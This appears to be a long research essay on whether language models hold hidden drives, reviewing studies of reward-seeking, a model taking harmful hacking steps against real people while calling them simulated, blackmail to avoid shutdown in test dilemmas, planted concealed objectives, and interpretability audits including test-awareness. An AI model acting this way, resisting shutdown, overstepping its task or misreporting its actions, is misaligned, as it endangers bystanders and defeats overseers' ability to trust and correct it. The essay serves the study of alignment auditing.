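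How varied the training is may help determine whether a model comes to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In a made-up example, 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in at most 10 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

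The argument assumes that what a model learns on one task carries over to others, and EleutherAI's researchers doubt that this holds for cheating in Qwen 3. It also doesn't show that the model pursues reward in particular. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would all do about equally well in training, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model that scored well because it wanted approval for its own sake would be hard to tell from one that wanted approval as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish the two.

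### Preferences over many outcomes

Another way to look for a general drive is to ask whether a model's preferences hang together. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, over and over, and tried to predict the choices from a single scale of value. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and

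P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of utilities could fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and argued that the larger models had value systems of their own. Some of the values were ugly. The fitted utilities implied, for example, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

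Critics doubt that the method measures values at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that trivial changes in how a question presents the options can change the preferences models express. A forced choice also requires a model with no preference to name one of two options, so any slight lean counts as a value.

Coherence alone is also weaker evidence of a drive than it seems. A model trained on human writing could answer consistently because that writing reflects fairly consistent opinions about what is better or worse. It could reproduce this ranking without acting on it, as a historian can describe what the Stoics valued without living by it. To show a drive, the ranking would have to predict what the model does on tasks where nobody asks for its preferences.

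### Judging an act and doing it

A model's actions can differ greatly from its answers. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took harmful steps against real people who had nothing to do with the test, and described them as simulated. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

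Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the notes from which the model resumed its work, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let it carry on or asked it directly about the situation. As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person, but when left to carry on, it attacked just as often as before. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most runs, but not all. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would cause harm, though for some the mismatch between answer and action depended on the exact question.

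This is very like Schopenhauer's repentant man, who keeps committing a fault he condemns, except that the man knows what he is doing when he relapses. Mythos 5 gave its judgment in one run and acted in another, and nobody had asked for a judgment in the runs where it acted. In many of those runs, its chain of thought never considered real-world harm. These differences weaken the case for seeing the model's answers as the intellect commenting on deeds that something else performs.

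Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model has a different disposition in each kind of situation, and neither is the true self behind the other. They could not test this explanation because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

They also describe the model's reasoning as motivated. When they asked whether the person was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable models from Anthropic, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

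This count applies Schopenhauer's test for bookkeepers, but it has a flaw. The person in the original incident was real, so a model arguing that the person was simulated had to rely on unsound arguments, whatever it favoured, while a model arguing for the truth had sound evidence to cite. A fairer count would include matched cases in which the person was simulated, to see whether the errors then favour the opposite conclusion or disappear. Still, the model claimed more often that the person was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support this, and ordinary error does not obviously explain the increase.

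If the reasoning served an end, Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably completing the assigned task. Anthropic reviewed similar incidents and likewise found biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In a wider set of simulated tests, when Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its chain of thought mostly cited practical obstacles, which fits the same explanation. Unlike Schopenhauer's man with a scruple, the model gave the less flattering reason for holding back.

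A tendency to complete whatever task comes along is fairly general, and in Mythos 5 it was strong enough to override a judgment the model could make well. But it has no fixed outcome, because its content, like that of deference to a hint, comes from whoever writes the prompt. It also may not last. Anthropic's later models attacked less often in the same tests, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the tendency had weakened.

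### Teaching reasons

Telling Mythos 5 the facts changed its answers but not its conduct, roughly as Schopenhauer would have predicted. Training a model on reasons has had much more effect on conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which Claude has a goal and an unethical way of pursuing it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the assistant was also likely to reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

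In a third set of examples, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The assistant gave a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step misconduct was 19 per cent.

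Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This seems to count against Schopenhauer, since these models learned reasons in one kind of situation and behaved better in another. His defenders have two replies. One is that training changed the model's parameters, which is more like altering someone's brain than persuading them with an argument, and that when researchers gave Mythos 5 only information, it had no effect on the attacks. That is fair as a description of the method, but the content of the text still determined what changed, since thousands of examples of the same good conduct with less reasoning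 did little.

The other reply is that the model wanted to behave well all along and only needed to learn how. As with the repentant man, no result could refute this unless someone had named the underlying want beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model faced an unfamiliar kind of task, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about how AIs behave in such stories. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. If a single striving lay beneath every character the model can write, it should not depend so much on the character's name.

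The trained character is therefore also a candidate for the will. It lasts through further training and influences conduct in different kinds of situations. It is also the candidate a model is most likely to report, because developers teach models to describe it. But it is incomplete. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, concluded that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

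These results fit together if the breadth of a disposition depends on how developers instil it. Learning the reasons for good deeds produced a broader habit than copying them did. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader in environments that encourage it. A model could therefore have both an admirable character and a tendency to seek reward, and which one governs an action might depend on the task.

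### Knowledge before inclination

In a language model, the closest thing to an intellect develops before the closest thing to a will. Schopenhauer describes the opposite order in a newborn child, which struggles and screams before it knows of anything to want. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* says that a model usually learns first to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to act in the world. After the first stage, it can continue a speech by a saint or a swindler but has no settled leaning towards either. Developers give it most of its lasting preferences later.

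Predicting text well doesn't require a model to favour any outcome in the world, so prediction need not be a blind striving that comes before the model's reasoning. A model that did strive for accuracy might steer people into repeating themselves, which would make their text easier to predict, but nothing in the evidence here suggests that models do this. If the striving lies in the pressure that training exerts, it belongs to the developer's procedure, just as a wish for faster animals belongs to the breeder.

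The reversal of Schopenhauer's order isn't perfect, because the training text already contains human wants. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown has learned a pattern of behaviour as well as a fact about fiction. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's blackmail to such stories. The pattern is an inclination of a sort, but the model acquired it as knowledge about characters, and other stories weakened it.

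Schopenhauer's will also has a body to maintain. In his view, the brain exists to find food and avoid danger for an organism that would otherwise die, and everything else people want develops from these needs. A model doesn't eat, tire or heal, and nothing it does in a conversation keeps it running the way hunting keeps an owl alive. Its parameters are stored in a file, and answering a question neither wears the file out nor renews it.

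Developers select among models by keeping the versions that score well and discarding others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misconduct of current models, though still "somewhat incoherent", increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and evaluation. This pattern is the closest parallel to an organism's struggle to survive. But selection can favour versions that score well even if none of them wants to be selected, and animals had to survive long before any could form a concept of survival.

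### Intelligence and ends

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a modern form of the idea that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about making paperclips, and thinking harder would help it make more of them without changing what it cares about.

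Schopenhauer would have agreed with the point of Bostrom's paperclip example, that reasoning well is not enough to make someone want the right things. He thought that head and heart vary independently from person to person, and that a cunning person's intelligence makes them better at getting what they want but no kinder.

Schopenhauer and Bostrom differ about whether wants can change. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it allows a mind's goals to change completely from one day to the next, through training or by accident. Bostrom does expect a capable agent to protect its goals, because a change would make it less likely to achieve them, but the agent could fail to protect them. Schopenhauer ruled out any such change. The results on teaching reasons count against a Schopenhauerian will in Claude, but not against the orthogonality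 thesis.

Bostrom and Schopenhauer also explain self-preservation differently. Schopenhauer treats it as the origin of wanting, whereas Bostrom treats it as a means to almost any goal, since a machine that has been switched off can't pursue its goal. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude justified blackmail by writing that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", meaning its capability to serve the goal in its instructions. This fits Bostrom's explanation, but it is only stated reasoning, and a model imitating a machine from a story would probably write much the same.

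Neither view predicts how intelligence and wants will be related in practice. The reinforcement learning that was meant to make o3 more capable also made it side more with the grader. Two things can be independent in principle and still grow together because the same training produces both. Bostrom can accept this easily, but it is harder for Schopenhauer to accept because he thought the intellect could develop for decades while character stayed as it was at birth.

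### Whether talk of drives is projection

A sceptic will say that all this reads human motives into statistics. People see intentions in the movements of simple shapes on a screen, and a system trained on human writing produces sentences that invite the same reading. The sceptic can also point out that the candidates for a will are inconsistent. Models cheat on one task and not on another, misbehave more under one name than under another, and act in ways that contradict what they say when asked. Researchers at Anthropic have asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. On the second view, there is no will to find behind a model's mistakes.

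The functional reply is that whether a model has a drive, in the sense used here, depends on what it does when circumstances change, and that a drive need not involve feelings. For example, "it protects its queen" predicts a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before, even though the program has no feelings about its queen. Attributing a drive is justified when it predicts new behaviour better than a list of past behaviour would. This approach also fits Gardner's reading of Schopenhauer, on which there is no hidden agent behind a person's conduct.

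The reply doesn't justify every use of the word "drive", because each supposed drive needs its own evidence. The hypothesis that o3 was seeking reward predicted that a late copy would keep or break its promises depending on what it believed about a grader, and the copy did. The same hypothesis led to a similar prediction about Olmo 3, which failed. A sceptic and a believer in drives could both accept these results and disagree mainly about how many more situations o3 would have to behave this way in before "drive" was the right word.

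## How interpretability could test for an unreported drive

Suppose a model recommends the Birch kettle in a paragraph about noise and guarantees, and researchers suspect it is trying to bring the kettle's maker more business. To show that the paragraph rationalises this drive, they would have to establish that the drive exists, caused the recommendation and shaped the paragraph, and that the paragraph doesn't mention it.

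Any of these can fail while the others hold. The drive may exist but make no difference when the Birch costs half as much. Or it may determine the recommendation while the paragraph is boilerplate that the model would have written about any kettle. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked paired questions with and without a hint. Their comparison establishes that the hint affected the answer and that the stated reasoning omitted it, but it doesn't test for a drive.

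Even showing that an explanation omits something takes some care. Eftekharizadeh searched 8,464 self-explanations for any mention of an expert whose opinion had appeared in the question. For one model, an automatic search flagged 41 explanations, but a manual check confirmed only 35. The search also missed eight genuine mentions across the four models. In seven of these, the software had cut the text off at 48 tokens, just before the noun that would have revealed the mention.

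### Finding a drive that someone planted

To test whether a method can find hidden drives, researchers plant one in a model and see whether auditors can find it, because they couldn't check the auditors' findings on a model whose drives are unknown. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective.

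The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that rates answers during training. First, the model read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Among other odd habits, the trained model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions.

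This is a good stand-in for what Schopenhauer describes, since very different acts have one unacknowledged source. The five biases left out of the second stage would also help to tell a drive from a collection of habits. A model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly would act on those five too, while 47 separate habits would give no reason to expect this.

Three out of four teams of human auditors who did not know the objective then found it, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. But Anthropic says the interpretability tools that worked in its earlier experiments did so by helping auditors trace the behaviour to the training data. If a drive emerged by itself, there might be no training documents to trace it to.

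### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which are meant to put the content of a model's activations into words. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two more copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations, h, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list. If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces the average of

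‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor's accuracy as its score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

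This training signal doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the scores kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model reading a passage must be "thinking about". A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The English is fluent because of these two measures, not because of the matching.

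They tried the method on the model with the planted objective. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, but it started as a copy of the altered model and so inherited what that model had learned. An automated auditor could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. According to Anthropic, auditors with the autoencoder identified the underlying motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

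The autoencoder helped auditors see what the model's odd habits had in common, which is the step from a list of dispositions to a drive, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. However, an auditor won by showing that the model had learned that its habits matched documented biases of reward models, which is different from showing that it aimed to exploit them. A model could store the fact that reward models score chocolate highly and separately have a habit of adding chocolate. In Schopenhauer's terms, the auditor may have mistaken something in the intellect for the will.

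The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor using it would have seen the biases without their common source.

### Planted drives and natural ones

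Sheshadri and colleagues compared many auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. They had trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most helpful additional tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0 per cent without using activations. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse on average with tools that read or altered activations than with chat alone.

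One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of this model, chat alone uncovered it in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into recognisable features, raised this to 8, and the varied openings raised it to 15. Interpretability revealed the scepticism, but less reliably than prompting the model in more ways.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the results of interpretability tools on planted behaviours depend strongly on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerged gradually and diffusely. Success rates on planted drives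 may therefore overstate success on natural ones.

The tools have so far done worse on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, while explaining a program, wrote that one function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had misled the model, which is a clear example of a local bias.

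They then asked another model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that reads activations did not improve its predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked. Such descriptions are therefore currently more useful for suggesting what to test than for replacing the test.

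### Signs of a suspicion the model does not state

Natural language autoencoders have also revealed something closer to an unreported motive. In one run of the test in which Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned being tested. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

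Anthropic reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect this suspicion. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural. For example, a formal chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just run an experiment. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became more or less frequent as expected, though some of the differences for the rewritten questions could have been due to chance.

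The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness of a test. On the blackmail test, they found less awareness this way than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage in a very long response.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that the experiments show it to be a belief about being tested. A state that detected artificial wording or a benchmark's layout would respond to all three changes in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare an artificial-looking request from a real user with a test disguised as an ordinary request, and then tell the model which was which.

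A drive is harder to detect if the model knows it is being tested, because the model might act on the drive only when it does not expect anyone to be checking. A test could then find nothing because the model was being cautious, even though the drive exists.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The autoencoders' descriptions sometimes contain false claims. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description may name the right dynasty but also a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than details, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

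They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training signal to curb this. The two results come from different models and measures, but in neither case did better reconstruction make the descriptions more truthful.

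Šekrst and Geld explain why a match shows that a description picks out the activation, but not that it correctly states what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not lower it.

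Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the claims they deleted were all about the text the model had read, such as "the passage concerns Korean history". A search for drives depends on claims about what the model is doing, such as "the model wants to please its grader".

A better check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a request for a random odd number, accompanied by a line of code stating that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of its activations at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and the edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted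 one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

Adding this direction to the model's activations at the same token made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random direction did. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so the description had captured something that affected the choice.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this something could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or an inclination towards certain outputs. They nonetheless recommend this kind of check for any claim about what an activation does. If editing the claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

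Even if the description was right, the researchers changed only what Schopenhauer would call a motive. They altered what the model took to be rewarded and left alone whatever makes it respond to rewards. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the preference for even numbers did not reappear when they used the public version of the model.

### A stricter standard of proof

Eftekharizadeh asks what it would take to show that a model uses the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. In these experiments, the cause was a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular option, always a wrong one. Over 2,116 multiple-choice questions, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 29.7 in Llama-3.2-1B. When asked why it had chosen the option, Qwen3-8B credited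 the expert in 6.4 per cent of cases. The other three models did so in at most 1.8 per cent.

The cue clearly affected the answers. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether it also affected the computation behind the explanations, using three common methods, each with a control to expose false positives.

Attribution is a search for a small set of components that accounts for most of an effect. In a preliminary trial with a more explicit cue, 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set of similar components. For the explanation, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the cue's effect was too weak to measure reliably. Components that help to write any fluent text will also affect an explanation, whether or not they carry information about the cue.

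Transfer copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. This moved the explanation by 0.194 of the effect of changing the cue itself, but activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. Inserting the activations had disturbed the explanation regardless of which option the cue named. After Eftekharizadeh corrected a misalignment between the two texts, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

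Decoding finds a direction in the activations that reveals which option the cue named. It worked extremely well, accounting for between 94 and 97 per cent of the relevant variation in the three main models. Eftekharizadeh then removed that direction v from the activations,

h ← h − (h · v)v

and measured how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word moved, as a share of the effect of actually changing the cue. In Qwen3-1.7B there was no detectable effect.

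### The direction with scrambled labels

Llama-3.2-3B gave the most promising result. Removing the direction changed the explanation only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did, but the interval ran from 0.22 to 0.35 per cent, so the effect was unlikely to be chance. Removing a random direction typical of the model's activations did not have this effect in any of three trials. At this point, many researchers would have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

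Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by randomly relabelling the options in each question used to find the direction, so that the labels no longer revealed which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to find a new direction from the same activations. This direction should carry no information about the expert's choice, yet removing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. Most of the cue's apparent influence therefore came from the procedure used to find the direction.

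If θ is the effect of the real direction and θ₀ that of the scrambled one, the standard looks at the ratio

R = |θ₀| / |θ|

and requires the upper end of its 95 per cent interval to stay below 0.5. In other words, a direction that carries no information about the cue must account for less than half of the effect. Llama-3.2-3B failed by a wide margin. The comparison was fair in one important respect, since both directions removed similar amounts from the activations. It was imperfect in another, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

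A small part of the effect may still be specific to the cue, because the real direction had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three trials. But the result shows that comparison with a random direction rules out little, and the experiment with odd and even numbers used that comparison. A fairer control there would be an irrelevant edit to the description that moved the activations equally far.

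The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on a different measure. Eftekharizadeh set the direction to the value it would have had if the expert had named another option, instead of removing the direction. This moved the explanation by about 0.05 per cent of the full effect, and the result passed in all three trials against both kinds of control.

This pass may not show that the model used the cue, for two reasons. First, the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever its direction. Second, the answer being explained stayed the same, so changing the expert's choice also turned an expert who agreed with the answer into one who disagreed, and the model may have responded to the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with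 both objections and leaves the threshold unchanged.

A drive would be harder to find than this cue. The cue is a single sentence at a known place in the text, and Eftekharizadeh could add, change or remove it. A disposition acquired in training may be weaker and spread over many components.

### A combined test

The following test combines these methods. Suppose researchers suspect a model has a drive to favour the Birch's maker, and have used an audit or a probe to find a direction v that seems to encode it.

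1. Write down the prediction. Before the test, researchers state which outcome the drive favours, in which tasks it should appear, and how large an effect would count. Eftekharizadeh's fourth model illustrates the danger of skipping this. On a preliminary set of questions, removing the direction had a clear effect, which disappeared on the final set.

2. Change the suspected drive and hold the question fixed. Researchers remove or reverse v and ask for a kettle in exactly the same words. Adding a sentence about the company would not do, because it would change the motive instead of the drive. They record the recommendation, and people who cannot see it judge which kettle the written reasons favour.

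3. Change the reasons and hold the drive fixed. Researchers take reasons that the model wrote without v, insert them into the unaltered model, and see which kettle it recommends. They then do the reverse.

4. Repeat the test in unrelated tasks. With the same v, and without adjusting it, they ask for a toaster, a summary of news about the company, and a program that could use either the company's software or a rival's. The requests should look like ordinary ones, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

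5. Compare with scrambled controls. Researchers shuffle the labels that they used to find v, find a new direction by the same procedure, and repeat the earlier steps with edits of equal size. Only the excess over this control counts as evidence.

6. Ask the model what influenced it, with v present and with v removed, in a setting that neither rewards nor penalises an admission. If the drive causes the report, removing the drive should change it.

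The second and third steps together show how much of the drive's influence passes through the written reasons. Let P(d, r) be the share of runs that recommend the Birch. Here d is 1 if the drive is intact and 0 if the researchers have removed it, while r is 1 if the reasons come from a run with the drive and 0 if they come from a run without it. Then

P(1,1) − P(0,0) = [P(0,1) − P(0,0)] + [P(1,1) − P(0,1)]

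The first bracket is the effect of the drive through the reasons, and the second is its effect by other routes. To take illustrative figures, suppose the model recommends the Birch in 80 per cent of runs with the drive, in 40 per cent without it, and in 70 per cent when the drive is gone but the reasons it shaped remain. The drive then adds 40 points, of which 30 pass through the reasons and 10 do not. The reasons are doing real work here, and they still omit the drive that shaped them. (Researchers should also measure P(1,0), since the split can come out differently if the drive affects how the model reads its own reasons.)

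This calculation applies only to a chain of thought. For self-explanations, the researchers would have to check whether removing v changes the explanation while the recommendation stays fixed, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiments.

The table sets out which results would favour each interpretation. "Shift" means a shift larger than the scrambled control produces.

| Interpretation | Changing v in the kettle question | Changing v in unrelated tasks | Stated reasons | Answers to direct questions |
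|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation of a drive | Recommendations shift | Outputs shift towards the same outcome | Favour a different kettle when v changes, but never mention the company's interests | May or may not reveal the drive |
| Local bias | Recommendations shift | No shift, or shifts with no common outcome | May or may not mention the bias | May or may not reveal the bias |
| Lack of access | Recommendations shift | Either result | Omit the cause | Do not change when v changes |
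| Faithful reasoning | No shift, or a shift that the reasons explain | Either result | Name what moved the model, and the answer changes if that reason does | Change when v changes, if v had an effect |

Lack of access can explain why a model doesn't mention a cause, whether that cause is a drive or a local bias. If the model leaves the company out of its reasoning but names it when asked, it has access to the influence, and something else explains the omission, such as a writing convention or a penalty in training. Comparing the components that matter for the choice with those that matter for the report, as Atkinson and colleagues did with washing machines, would help show whether an accurate answer comes from the drive itself.

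Faithful reasoning is also compatible with a strong drive in the second and fourth steps, provided that the model states the drive openly.

Convincing evidence of rationalisation would need to include everything in the first row. A shift across tasks with no change in the reasons would show a hidden drive alongside reasoning that is independent of it.

### What a negative result cannot show

If the test finds nothing, the drive may still exist. Eftekharizadeh's experiments changed activations along one direction at one position, or copied whole components between runs. Both methods could miss an influence that is spread over many positions or that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes from a failed test only that the effect is "not established" for the route tested.

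The direction may also come from the wrong layer, as when the autoencoder trained on a later layer missed the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information in activations may be impossible for a model to put into words. A drive that matters only in unusual circumstances will not show up in answers to questions about kettles and toasters.

The low success rate of current audits limits what one failure can mean. Take an illustrative case in which a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden drive. An audit finds such drives 15 per cent of the time, as in Anthropic's better result, and never reports one that isn't there. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability becomes

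0.20 × 0.85 / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80) ≈ 0.175

so it has fallen by only two and a half points. Ten independent failures would bring it down to about 5 per cent. But repeated audits with the same tool are not independent if the tool is blind to that kind of drive, in which case the tenth failure adds nothing to the first.

Researchers could learn what the test can detect by planting drives of known strength in copies of the model. If the test reliably detected a planted drive that changed one recommendation in ten, but did not detect the suspected drive in the original model, that would be good evidence against a drive of similar strength in the tasks tried. The evidence would be weaker if natural drives are harder to find than planted ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues suspect.
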